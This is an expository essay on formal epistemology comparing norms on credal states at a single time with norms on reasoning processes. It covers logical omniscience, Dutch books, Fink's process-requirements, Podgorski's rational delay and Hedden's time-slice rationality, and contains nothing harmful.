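# Norms on reasoning processes and norms on credences at a single time

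## Credences, time and reasoners with limited computing power

Formal epistemology represents a person's opinions as numbers, called credences, and asks which patterns of credences are rational. Most formal theories set conditions on a person's credences at a single moment, and only someone certain of every truth of logic could fully meet them. Nobody has that certainty, so some philosophers and computer scientists instead assess the steps by which a reasoner arrives at an opinion, how her opinions develop over time, or the program that generates them. A reasoner can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

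The dominant formal theory is Bayesian epistemology. Its basic notion is the credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. All of a person's credences at one time make up her credal state. Bayesians hold that a credal state should obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is below 0.
- Every logical truth has credence 1.
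- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

A credal state that obeys these axioms is coherent.

The best-known argument for coherence is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone with credence 0.75 in a claim should find it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* concerns an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If the claim is that it will rain tomorrow, she pays $75 for a ticket on rain and $30 for a ticket on no rain, $105 in all. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so she loses $5 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Credences that violate the probability axioms always allow one, and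 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent credences never do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the agent's credences are faulty even if she never bets, because she values the two tickets at $105 when together they can only be worth $100.

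Bayesians add a second norm, conditionalization, for responding to new evidence. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any claim X should equal her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. Suppose a fair die lies under a cup, and her credence is 1/6 that it shows a six and 1/2 that it shows an even number. If someone reliable tells her that the number is even, her new credence in a six should be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

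### Certainty about a remote digit of π

The axiom about logical truths causes the trouble. Writers on the problem usually count theorems of arithmetic as logical truths, because these theorems follow by logic from axioms that the reasoner already accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the result with the 87,653rd digit of π. If this digit is a 7, there is no possible situation in which 1+1=2 and the digit is something else, so "1+1=2" entails "the digit is 7". Whenever A entails B, a coherent reasoner is at least as confident of B as of A, because B is true in every case where A is true. She has credence 1 that 1+1=2, so she must also have credence 1 that the digit is 7, even if she has never computed it. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation, and her credence that it is a 7 must be 0.

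She cannot coherently have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits. Yet most people would choose those credences before doing any calculation, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard them as right for digits that a reasoner has no efficient way to predict. Coherence instead requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and knowing everything that follows from what one knows. This requirement also applies to research mathematics. Their paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, for which mathematicians in 2016 had a good deal of evidence but no proof. A coherent reasoner would have had no use for that evidence, because she would have been certain of the answer from the start.

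One could weaken the axiom to cover only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, which anyone can in principle check by writing out a truth table. The axiom would then no longer cover claims about π. But this helps only a little, because the truth table for a formula built from 300 independent sentences has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The betting argument is also much weaker here. Suppose the reasoner, with her credence of 0.1, sells for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7. The digit is in fact 7, so she is certain to lose $90. In the rain case, anyone who can add 75 and 30 can foresee the loss, but here she could foresee it only by doing the calculation she has not done. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that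 a bookmaker can run a Dutch book of this kind just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not. If a "sure loss" has to be one that the reasoner can foresee, the argument does not apply to her credence of 0.1. It therefore gives her a good reason to repair the incoherence she can find, but a much weaker reason to worry about the rest.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage put it in terms of money. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for "the cost of thinking" without paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year that the difficulty is entirely general. Hacking proposed, roughly,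 that a reasoner's credences have to respect an entailment only once she has established it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her credences should be before then, when she most needs guidance.

Other Bayesians keep the standard axioms and reinterpret what they require. Some allow a person to have no credence about the digit at all, provided that any credence she does have in a logical truth is 1. This doesn't help Savage's bettor, who has to name a price. Others treat coherence as an ideal for credences and separate it from what a person ought to do in her actual situation. Someone who has not detected an incoherence need not be at fault for failing to remove it at once. This second reply is defensible, but it still leaves the bettor without advice. Any advice for her would have to concern which method of calculation to use and when to stop.

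### States, steps, trajectories and algorithms

Suppose that Nora wants to know the 87,653rd digit and that it is a 7. A state norm applies to her credences at a given moment, and the standard example is coherence. A process norm applies to the steps by which she forms or revises them. It might require, for instance, that she carry a 1 correctly. A trajectory norm applies to her whole sequence of credal states, whatever produced it, and might require that her credence in each possible digit eventually settle down. Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, is a demanding trajectory norm. It requires that no efficient betting strategy make unlimited profits against the sequence. An algorithm norm applies to the procedure Nora uses, judged over all the problems it might be used on and not just this one.

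Suppose Nora becomes certain that the digit is a 7 because she has always liked that number. Her credences on the question now match those of a logically omniscient reasoner, and no bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on her over it. But she has done no reasoning, and betting on one's favourite number will fail at about nine positions in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books describes a similar case, in which someone has to quote odds on a sentence, knowing that logic alone settles whether it is true but not knowing which way. She may do better to quote 1 or 0, because an extreme value might be correct and a middling one leaves her open to a sure loss. The middling credence can still be more reasonable, since it reflects the information she has.

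Now suppose that Nora does the work, computing tighter and tighter upper and lower bounds on π. When she has to stop, the two bounds agree on every digit before the 87,653rd, where the lower bound has a 7 and the upper bound an 8. Nothing she has found favours either, so she gives each a credence of 0.5. Her credal state is incoherent, and she would sell a $100 ticket on the correct digit for $50. But every step she took was sound, and she has ruled out eight of the ten possible digits. In abstracts on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophical work, the philosopher Julia Staffel calls an attitude formed during deliberation, before the thinker has settled what her information shows, a transitional attitude. Nora's procedure finds the right digit at every position if it runs long enough, but it might find hardly any in an hour. An algorithm norm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies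 how much time and memory the procedure may use.

In a third version of the story, Nora has a fast program that gives the wrong digit at one position in fifty. This is one of those positions, and the output is a 3. She knows the program's record and nothing else about the digit, so she sets her credence in a 3 at 0.98. Her credal state is the worst so far, since she is nearly certain of a falsehood, but it is hard to find a step she should have taken differently. Her credences are also well calibrated over many positions, meaning that the claims to which she gives 0.98 turn out true about 98% of the time. But a reasoner who gives 0.1 to every digit at every position is about as well calibrated as Nora and computes nothing. A useful algorithm norm must therefore also give credit for informative answers, which raises the question of how much extra computing a more informative answer is worth.

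Trajectories and algorithms are easy to confuse, because a program produces a sequence and one tends to see only the sequence. Suppose two programs report, with full confidence, the first 100,000 digits of π in order, but one calculates them and the other looks them up in a stored table. Their trajectories are identical, so they satisfy the same trajectory norms over that stretch. Their algorithms still differ, and the program with the table could not give the digits of the square root of 2 if asked.

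### Norms over time and norms on processes

Philosophers also divide norms by time. A synchronic norm applies to the attitudes that a reasoner has at one time, and a diachronic norm applies to how her attitudes at different times must relate. Coherence is synchronic and conditionalization is diachronic. A diachronic norm need not be a norm on processes, and conditionalization is not one, although it looks like an instruction for calculating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, credences ought to change "as if" the person had set the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and then scaled up the rest by a common factor. Other procedures with the same effect are equally acceptable.

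In the example of the die under the cup, suppose one listener hears that the number is even and divides 1/6 by 1/2. Another hears the same news and has never heard of conditionalization, but whenever anyone speaks to her, she doubles her credence in each even number and reduces her credence in each odd number to zero. Both end with credence 1/3 in a six, and both have satisfied the norm, because conditionalization relates the credences before the news to the credences after it and places no condition on what happens in between.

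A person can also violate conditionalization while reasoning impeccably. In 1915 Einstein derived from general relativity a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. On the usual reading of conditionalization, a person with no new evidence should not change her credences. Nora breaks the same rule each time she tightens her bounds on π. Some Bayesians answer that Einstein learned the logical fact that his theory entails the old data, and that he could conditionalize on that. But then he must previously have been less than certain of this fact, and Bas van Fraassen argued that such uncertainty contradicts the coherence that the same Bayesians assume. The objection looks sound to the extent that "coherent" keeps its full meaning.

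There is some doubt about how far conditionalization is a diachronic norm. The main arguments for it, including the betting argument, support the norm that anyone who has a plan for responding to a piece of evidence should plan to conditionalize on it. A person has a plan at a single time, so this norm is synchronic, and it leaves open whether she must later carry the plan out. Defenders of time-slice Bayesianism, such as Brian Hedden, go further and hold that rational credences depend only on one's total evidence at the time, not on earlier credences. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends the opposite view, that norms on how beliefs change are compelling enough to override the familiar demand that belief be in proportion to the evidence.

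None of these positions settles anything about processes. Staffel (2026) discusses the relationship between attitude norms and process norms separately, in comments on David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. Schneider (2021) defines a state-requirement as one that requires a person to be, or to remain, in a certain state. Remaining in a state takes time, so a norm on states can cover a week without concerning any step of reasoning. A process-requirement requires her to undergo a process, and it can apply at a single moment. For example, at noon Nora may be working through the next step of her calculation or staring out of the window, and her credences may be the same either way.

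## Two people with the same inconsistent attitudes, one of whom is correcting them

In *The Function of Normative Process-Requirements* (2012), Julian Fink describes two men, Jack and Jim, who can hear their neighbours screaming for help from a house that is about to burn down. Morality requires each man to intend to help, but neither intends to yet. Jack has deliberately begun to form the intention and will soon have it, while Jim feels nothing. They are otherwise identical. Fink argues that Jack is already the more moral of the two, and that only a requirement on processes can account for the difference.

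Fink means the argument to cover rationality as well as morality, and the example is easy to adapt. If both men believe that they ought to help and neither intends to, each has the mismatch between judgement and intention that philosophers call akrasia. Or both might believe that the corner shop is open today and that it is closed today, while only Jack has noticed and begun to work out which belief to drop. These examples concern beliefs and intentions rather than credences, but Nora was in Jack's position when she had to stop calculating her digit of π. Her credences at that point were incoherent, though she had reached them by sound steps.

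### Broome on states and Kolodny on processes

For the philosopher John Broome, a person is rational at a given moment if her attitudes at that moment fit together properly. She should not believe both a claim and its negation, for instance, and she should intend to do whatever she believes she ought to do. A snapshot of her mind would be enough to show whether she complies, and a snapshot of Jack and Jim would show two equally irrational men. (Time-slice Bayesians take a similar view of credences.)

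Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 and 2007 that rational requirements govern processes. One reason is that people ordinarily call someone irrational for how she forms and revises her attitudes as well as for the attitudes themselves. The other is that requirements have to guide us, and so must call for some response. Forming an intention is a response, but Kolodny doubted that being in a state could be one. Under his version of the requirement against akrasia, therefore, someone who believes that she ought to do something but does not intend to do it must form the intention on the basis of that belief.

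Fink rejects both reasons. He imagines someone who believes that he ought to exercise but is too lazy to form the intention. His laziness explains why he is irrational, and with some effort he could overcome it. But a requirement that his attitudes fit together is not a requirement to stop being lazy, because laziness is not a conflict among attitudes. So even if a failure explains why someone is less than fully rational, it does not follow that rationality requires him to correct it. A requirement on states can also give guidance, because it can prompt a process. Someone who knows that she should not have contradictory intentions, and notices that she does, can drop one of them.

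Kolodny was also inclined to think that all rational requirements are process requirements, which is harder to defend. A requirement to form an attitude can apply only to someone who lacks that attitude. A person whose attitudes were already in perfect order would then be under no rational requirements, and so could not comply with any. Fink contrasts her with a perfectly moral person, who is still under a requirement not to kill and complies with it.

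### Wide and narrow scope

Broome and Kolodny also disagree about the logical form of rational requirements. Suppose that Ruth believes she ought to put her savings into a scheme that a stranger described to her on the phone. The requirement against akrasia has two readings:

- **Narrow scope:** if Ruth believes that she ought to invest, then rationality requires her to intend to invest.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires of Ruth that, if she believes that she ought to invest, she intends to invest.

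On the narrow reading, Ruth's belief is enough to require her to intend to invest. The wide reading rules out only having the belief without the intention, so she could also comply by giving up the belief. Broome prefers the wide reading. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, the narrow reading has the awkward consequence that Ruth's foolish belief gives her a reason to hand over her savings. Kolodny accepts the narrow reading for some requirements and concludes that people do not always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

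He also argues that the choice between the readings hardly matters if the requirements govern states. On either reading, Ruth violates the requirement if she has the belief but lacks the intention, and complies if she has both. The readings differ only if she lacks the belief, in which case she satisfies the wide requirement but merely fails to violate the narrow one, which does not apply to her. According to Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, Broome similarly holds that replacing a wide requirement with the corresponding narrow one makes no difference to who is fully rational.

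For processes, the choice between narrow and wide requirements does matter. Ruth has the belief but lacks the intention, and now has to resolve the conflict. A narrow process requirement would have her form the intention, while a wide one would also let her drop the belief instead. Kolodny thinks that some process requirements are narrow, and he has a point about the direction of reasoning. Ruth can reason from "I ought to invest" to an intention to invest, but she cannot sensibly reason from her lack of that intention to the conclusion that investing would be a bad idea. To give up the belief by reasoning, she needs to think about the stranger and the scheme.

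A defender of the wide reading can accept all of this, because a requirement can rule out a combination of attitudes without implying that every way of escaping it is good reasoning. The asymmetry Kolodny noticed may come from separate norms on reasoning, and Broome's later work develops a view of that kind.

In *Synchronic Requirements and Diachronic Permissions* (2015), Broome holds that rationality imposes requirements on attitudes at a single time but regulates reasoning, which takes time, through permissions. Ruth may reason from her belief to the intention, but she need not do so at any particular moment. If she stops to answer the door, she breaks no rule of reasoning, although she still violates the synchronic requirement against akrasia. Each synchronic requirement seems to have a matching diachronic permission, but Broome admits that he can find no systematic relation between them,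 so he finds it puzzling how reasoning that follows the permissions can reliably lead people to meet the requirements. Ruth's case shows part of the difficulty. She would meet the wide requirement equally well by forming the intention or by dropping the belief, but she may reason directly from her current attitudes only to the intention, so the permission cannot be worked out from the requirement alone.

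### Can anyone comply with a process requirement?

Before he devised the case of Jack and Jim, Fink held that rationality imposes no process requirements. *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?* (Fink 2011) starts from Broome's complaint that Kolodny's examples of process requirements mention only states. One of them requires a person to intend to do what she believes she has conclusive reason to do, and intending is a state. Kolodny might answer that someone who lacks the intention has to change to comply. But if she believes she has conclusive reason to get a flu vaccination and does not intend to get one, complying involves both undergoing a process and ending up in a state, so the same requirement would be both a process requirement and a state requirement. Fink therefore classifies requirements by their content, so that a process requirement has to mention a process, such as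 forming an intention.

His argument against such requirements uses an intention to visit Bratislava:

1. A person can form this intention only while she lacks it, just as she cannot drive to New York if she is already there.
2. Rationality requires of her only what she can do, so a requirement to form the intention applies to her only while she lacks it.
3. She complies with the requirement only once she has finished forming the intention.
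4. By then she has the intention, and the requirement no longer applies to her.

It follows that nobody can ever comply with the requirement, and Fink concludes that it is not a genuine requirement of rationality.

Step 3 is the weak one. When a fire alarm sounds and a rule requires everyone to leave the building, people walking down the stairs are complying with the rule even though they are still inside. Fink gives up this step in the 2012 paper, where he holds that a person complies from the moment she starts forming the intention until she has it. He calls this "in-the-process satisfaction". He can keep the other steps, because the requirement now applies to her while she can comply with it.

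### Fink's argument from degrees of rationality

This change makes room for process requirements but does not show that there are any. To show that, Fink relies on what he calls the minimal comparative principle. If two people are under the same requirements, one is more moral than the other if and only if he complies with at least one more requirement, and the same goes for rationality. Jack is more moral than Jim, Fink says, because he is changing in a moral direction. They are in the same states, so Jack cannot be complying with an additional state requirement. The only difference between them is that Jack is forming an intention. There must therefore be a requirement to form it that Jack is complying with and Jim is not.

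In the case of the lazy man, Fink rejected a similar inference, from the fact that someone falls short to a requirement that they remove the cause. But the lazy man is irrational because he lacks an intention, and a state requirement already covers that. Jack and Jim lack the same intention, so a state requirement cannot distinguish between them.

Fink's condition that the process be successful raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose that a third neighbour, Joe, is in exactly the same state as Jack until a falling branch knocks him out, a second before he would have formed the intention. On Fink's definition, Jack was complying with the requirement in the moments before the branch fell and Joe was not. Jack was therefore already the more moral of the two, although they differed only in what was about to happen. Elsewhere in the same paper, Fink rejects a requirement because it would let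 a person's future move towards consistency raise her rationality now, and his own condition seems open to the same objection. He could drop the condition and give both men credit for having started. That would be more plausible, but the requirement would then be closer to a requirement to try to form the intention than to a requirement to form it.

### Schneider's reply that states are enough

Leonhard Schneider (2021), in *An Analysis of Fink's Argument in Favour of Normative Process-Requirements*, tentatively rejects the argument after asking what Jack's process consists of. In Schneider's example it has two basic steps. First, Jack intends to promote happiness and believes that helping people in danger promotes happiness, so he forms an intention to help people in danger. Then, because he believes that his neighbours are in danger, he forms an intention to help them. After the first step,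 Jack has an intention that Jim lacks. Morality can plausibly require people to have that intention, and this state requirement is enough to explain why Jack deserves more credit.

For the moral case this is a good reply. It works less well for the two men with contradictory beliefs about the shop. Suppose that both also believe that yesterday was Saturday and that the shop never opens on Sundays, but have not put these beliefs together. Jack now works out that today is Sunday, and is about to give up his belief that the shop is open. His attitudes are not clearly in better order than Jim's. He has drawn a conclusion that he had previously missed, but he has also acquired a new conflict, because he now believes that today is Sunday, that the shop never opens on Sundays and that it is open today. He has made progress, yet a count of the conflicts in his mind could easily put him behind Jim.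 (Staffel's standard for unfinished reasoning would instead consider whether his new belief fits the reasoning he has done so far.)

Schneider's reply also does not cover the moments when Jack is partway through his first basic step and has not yet formed any new mental state. Schneider argues that Jack deserves no extra credit at that point. What goes on within a basic step is subconscious, so Jack cannot notice it or decide to stop it. And because he and Jim have the same mental states, capacities and dispositions, it is luck that Jack is taking the step and Jim is not. Schneider concedes that this may not fit Fink's description of Jack as forming the intention deliberately.

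The appeal to luck is more convincing for morality than for rationality. People do not generally choose their beliefs, yet someone who believes an obvious contradiction is irrational even if he could not help it. If the rationality of beliefs does not depend on control, it is hard to see why the rationality of the reasoning that connects them should.

Fink and Schneider both assume that Jack can earn credit only by complying with a requirement. Broome's permissions suggest an alternative. Jack is reasoning in a way that a permission allows, and Jim, who is not reasoning at all, breaks no norm on reasoning. We can then judge their attitudes equally defective and also judge that Jack is reasoning well, without combining the two judgements into a single degree of rationality. Fink's comparative principle rules this out, but he gives little argument for the principle. Without it, Jack's case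 supports judging people's reasoning as well as their attitudes, but it does not establish a requirement to reason.

### What reasoning can and cannot repair

So far the discussion has assumed that Jack's reasoning, if he continues, will make his attitudes consistent. Broome asks whether reasoning can do this at all, and Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) formalized his theory in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* to find out.

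In the model, a person's mind at a given time is a set C of mental states, such as a belief that it is raining or a preference for tea over coffee. A reasoning rule consists of a set P of premise states and a single conclusion state c. If C contains every state in P, applying the rule adds c, giving C ∪ {c}. Otherwise the rule changes nothing. She applies all her rules until none adds anything new. This follows Broome's view that reasoning leads from attitudes a person has to a further attitude. She cannot reason from or to the absence of an attitude.

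A set of rules achieves a requirement if every possible mind satisfies the requirement after applying the rules. Dietrich and colleagues also want reasoning to preserve consistency, so that the rules never make a consistent mind inconsistent. They call a mind consistent if a fully rational mind could have all its states, perhaps along with others. They then consider three types of requirement.

Under a closedness requirement, anyone who has certain attitudes must also have a particular further one. If Anna prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she should prefer tea to cocoa. If she doesn't yet, a rule with the first two preferences as premises will add the third. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, for any theory of rationality, some set of rules achieves all its closedness requirements and preserves consistency. Their proof assigns a rule to each closedness requirement. Any consistent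 set of attitudes is part of some fully rational set, which already contains every conclusion the rules could add. Reasoning with these rules therefore never takes a person outside that rational set. The requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do is also a closedness requirement, so if Jack is akratic, believing that he ought to help but not intending to, he can form the intention by reasoning.

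A consistency requirement forbids a combination of attitudes, and no set of reasoning rules can make someone satisfy such a requirement. For example, Jack believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed. His reasoning can add the beliefs that today is Sunday, that the shop never opens on Sundays, and even that he ought not to believe it is open. But he will still hold both original beliefs, because no rule can remove either of them.

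Completeness requirements demand at least one attitude from a list. Economists commonly require people to rank any two options, so Ben, who has never compared tea with coffee, should prefer one of them or be indifferent. A rule with no premises could make him prefer tea. But if he already prefers coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, preferring tea to coffee would create a cycle and make his consistent preferences inconsistent. A rule that applied only when he had no conflicting preferences would avoid the problem, but it would have to start from the absence of those preferences. In general, rules that preserve consistency cannot achieve a completeness requirement if every attitude on its list would make some consistent person's attitudes inconsistent.

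The same difficulty affects a choice between equally good options. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay, cannot decide and starves. Broome answers that the donkey may have one rule for forming an intention to go left and another for forming an intention to go right, and can choose which to apply. In the model both rules apply, so the donkey may end up with both intentions and no way of reasoning itself out of either. Giving it only the rule for going left does not help if it already intends to go right.

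These results matter for economics because economists often blame violations of their axioms on errors in reasoning, which assumes that someone who reasoned without error would satisfy the axioms. People sometimes choose differently in two settings although nothing relevant has changed. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have made no mistake. They may have no preference between the options, so automatic processes settle the choice.

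The negative result about consistency follows almost immediately from the assumption that reasoning only adds attitudes, so its importance depends on whether that assumption is right. Broome thinks that automatic processes normally keep people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues think that reasoning can help these processes in several ways. It might undermine the grounds of a belief, which then disappears by itself. It might produce a new belief that prevents an older one from being renewed. Or a belief reached consciously might displace a conflicting one held without awareness. On this account, Jack's reasoning about Sunday can still help him to stop believing that the shop is open, but it does not remove that belief on its own.

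The assumption that reasoning can only add attitudes is harder to maintain for credences. When Nora's calculation leaves only two possible digits, she raises her credence that the digit is 7 from 0.1 to 0.5. Under that assumption, she would now have both credences in the same claim. A model of her reasoning has to let the new credence replace the old one.

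## A thinker who has not yet caught up with new evidence

Replacing one credence with another takes time. Priya is waiting at a station, sure that her train will leave at 9:10, when she hears that it has been cancelled. She needs a second or so to take this in, and a few more minutes to work out that she will miss her connection and therefore her meeting. Until then, her opinions lag behind her evidence. In *Rational Delay* (2017), Abelard Podgorski calls this lag rational delay. He argues that it undermines every norm that directly governs attitudes such as belief and intention, and that the basic norms of rationality govern processes such as deliberation.

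### The argument from delay

Na'aman (2020), in *Emotions and Process Rationality*, sets out the argument in detail. Its target sounds like common sense: if a person's reasons at a given time favour an attitude, rationality requires her to have that attitude at that time. The trouble comes in four steps:

1. A finite thinker needs some time to form an attitude in response to a reason.
2. There is therefore always an interval in which she has the reason but not yet the attitude.
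3. Throughout that interval she violates the norm, however quickly and carefully she is thinking.
4. But someone who is responding well to a new reason is not irrational just because she hasn't finished.

Even a very quick thinker would violate the norm for an instant, because a response comes after the thing it responds to. A creature whose beliefs changed at exactly the moment its evidence changed would comply, but its beliefs would only vary with the evidence, not respond to it. Podgorski thinks it perverse to hold people to the standard of such a creature.

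One could reply that Priya does not have the reason until she has taken in the announcement. That may be right about the first second, but it does not cover the next few minutes, when she has understood the announcement and knows the timetable but has not yet put the two together. Na'aman makes the general point that the argument needs only a good number of cases in which people have a reason before anyone could reasonably expect them to have formed the attitude.

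Nora's digit of π is an extreme case. If logical support counts as a reason, the norm allows her no time to calculate the digit, so it requires logical omniscience.

Podgorski thinks the problem affects nearly all synchronic norms. The ban on inconsistent beliefs is an example, since anyone who learns something that contradicts an old belief needs a moment to drop that belief. He allows a possible exception for norms that concern a single belief in isolation, such as a ban on believing "it is raining and it is not raining".

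### Why a grace period does not help

The obvious repair is to allow some time, so that if a person's reasons favour an attitude at one time, the norm requires her to have it at some appropriate later time. This norm is diachronic, but it still governs states. Whether it works depends on what "appropriate" means, because the norm would still count good thinkers as irrational if the period were too short, and would excuse bad ones if it were too long.

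It is hard to see how any time limit could be right. Suppose that Karl, at the next table, is booked on the same train and also has a meeting to get to. He and Priya each take five minutes to realise that they will be late, but Priya spends the time looking up connections, while Karl looks at the cakes because he would rather not think about it. Any time limit that allows her delay also allows his.

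The period could instead depend on what is psychologically possible for the person. But someone who faints halfway through her reasoning misses the deadline without being irrational, and so does someone whose thinking is slow because she is ill. The norm could make exceptions for such cases, and Podgorski grants that a norm with enough exceptions might be true. But it would then require little more than that a person reach the attitude in the time good thinking would take her. The norm on states would hold only because it follows from what good thinking involves.

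### Podgorski's norm on considering a question

Podgorski therefore starts with norms on the process of thinking. His example, which he calls Consideration, applies to a person who is considering whether a claim is true. She must take into account only the evidence for and against the claim, and she may conclude by believing it only if the evidence she has considered favours it sufficiently. The norm does not require her to finish by a certain time or to have any particular attitude at any particular moment.

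Priya complies with Consideration for the whole five minutes. Podgorski thinks that a slow change of mind can still be faulty, but that the fault lies in whatever made it slow. He describes patterns among a rational person's attitudes as "the shadows cast by properly functioning processes".

Karl's case is more difficult because he is not considering whether he will miss his meeting, so he does not violate Consideration. Broome's permissions to reason don't cover his case either. Podgorski needs a further norm about when to take up a question, and a norm that requires Karl to start soon enough looks a lot like another deadline. Na'aman is also unsure whether process norms can explain every badly timed change of mind, and thinks they may be vague in ways of their own. Na'aman concludes only that some basic norms govern processes, and leaves open Podgorski's stronger claim that all of them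 do.

Consideration also depends on the idea that evidence can "sufficiently" favour a claim, a relation that holds whether or not anyone is thinking. A philosopher who regards this relation as the basic standard can treat norms on considering as advice for meeting it. Podgorski concedes that the argument from delay has little force against people who think rational requirements are ideals that only a far more powerful mind could satisfy.

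### Hedden and Moss on the single moment

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden thinks that a person does not have to agree with her earlier self any more than with other people who have the same evidence. He compares a physicist called Frank with a lecture hall full of physicists. Frank changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. The physicists in the hall favour different interpretations, but each sticks to one. Hedden thinks the two cases differ only in evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, whereas the physicists in the hall have probably read and seen different things. If they all had exactly the same evidence, they too would be required to agree.

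He defines time-slice rationality by two claims:

- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes a person ought to have at a time does not directly depend on what attitudes she has at other times.
- **Impartiality:** when she is working out what attitudes to have, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Sarah Moss defended a similar view in the same year. She holds that what is rational for a person at a time depends entirely on that person's mental states at that time, and that facts of this kind are the only fundamental facts about rationality. Whether someone is a rational person in general derives from these facts.

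In one of Hedden's arguments, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But if Lefty learns something, we can work out from her evidence what she should believe without settling that question. Conditionalization relates a person's credences to her own earlier ones, so it applies to Lefty only if she is the same person as the woman in New York.

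Hedden's other argument is that being rational means believing sensibly given one's perspective, and that a person's perspective consists of her present mental states. He illustrates it with Frank Arntzenius's story about a traveller to Shangri-La. A fair coin toss decides whether she travels through the mountains or along the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians of the city will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when she arrives. She goes through the mountains, and on the way she is rightly certain of it. Once inside the city, she would seem to remember mountains whichever way she had come, so her credence that she came through the mountains should fall to 0.5. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so conditionalization requires her to stay certain. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. Conditionalization would require someone who is sure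 today that she had cereal for breakfast to remain sure in ten years, when she can no longer remember the meal.

### A synchronic replacement for conditionalization

Hedden's replacement, Synchronic Conditionalization, uses a probability function P that represents how plausible each claim is before any evidence comes in. If a person's total evidence at a time is E, her credence in any claim H at that time should be P(H | E), the probability of H given E, whatever her earlier credences were.

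The die under the cup shows how Hedden's norm compares with the older rule, conditionalization. Suppose that P gives each number 1/6. A player first learns that the number is even, so her credence in a six should be 1/3. She then learns that it is greater than three, which leaves four and six, so her credence should be 1/2. Both rules give these results. But if she has forgotten that the number is even by the time she learns that it is greater than three, her total evidence leaves four, five and six, and Hedden's norm gives 1/3. Conditionalization still gives 1/2, because it starts from the credences she had just before the second piece of news, whether or not she remembers the reason for them. In general, the two rules agree until a person loses evidence.

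The norm's drawback is its reliance on the function P. It rules out Frank's changes of mind only if there is exactly one rational response to any body of evidence, a thesis known as Uniqueness. If there were several, Frank could move among them all day and be rational at every moment. Hedden admits that repeated attempts to derive a unique function from a few formal principles have failed. He suggests that less formal considerations, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, may single one out, or that a rational person in effect holds a whole set of functions at once.

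Uniqueness may not even be enough to deal with Frank's case. Podgorski (2016) points out in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that Uniqueness keeps a person's beliefs stable only if her evidence is stable. If evidence consists of a person's beliefs or knowledge, Frank's evidence may change along with his opinions. If it consists of a person's present experiences, there is too little of it to support most of what she believes.

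There is also a betting argument for conditionalization. Suppose that a person has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.75 in H given E, but that her credence in H would be only 0.65 if she learned E. A bookmaker offers her these bets, adding a cent each time to make them attractive:

| Bet | When | If E and H | If E and not H | If not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | now | wins $25 | loses $75 | nothing |
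| 2 | now | wins $5 | wins $5 | loses $5 |
| 3 | only if she learns E | loses $35 | wins $65 | no bet |

Each bet looks fair to her when she takes it, but she loses a cent or two less than $5 in every column. Hedden compares her to the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Two people can reach a bad joint result without either being irrational, and he thinks the same is true of a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday. The comparison shows that the betting argument works only for people who already think a person's earlier and later selves have to be consistent with each other, but it does not show that Hedden is right.

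In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Ryan Doody tries to explain why people so often think there are norms of rationality that apply over time, if there are none. He argues that people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, and that a series of choices looks irrational when the person could have hidden something unflattering and failed to. Suppose someone sells a concert ticket for $50 and buys it back an hour later for $60. If she had kept the ticket, nobody would have known that she had wavered. This is a plausible account of how we react to choices, but it explains less about reasoning, because a fallacy seems faulty even when nobody else knows about it.

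### Lost and conflicting evidence

Jennifer Carr, who defends diachronic norms in *Don't Stop Believing*, objects that the time-slice view permits people to discard evidence. A restaurant owner, Marco, might forget every bad review because he badly wants his food to be excellent. By Friday he would remember only praise, and his confidence in the food would fit everything he remembers.

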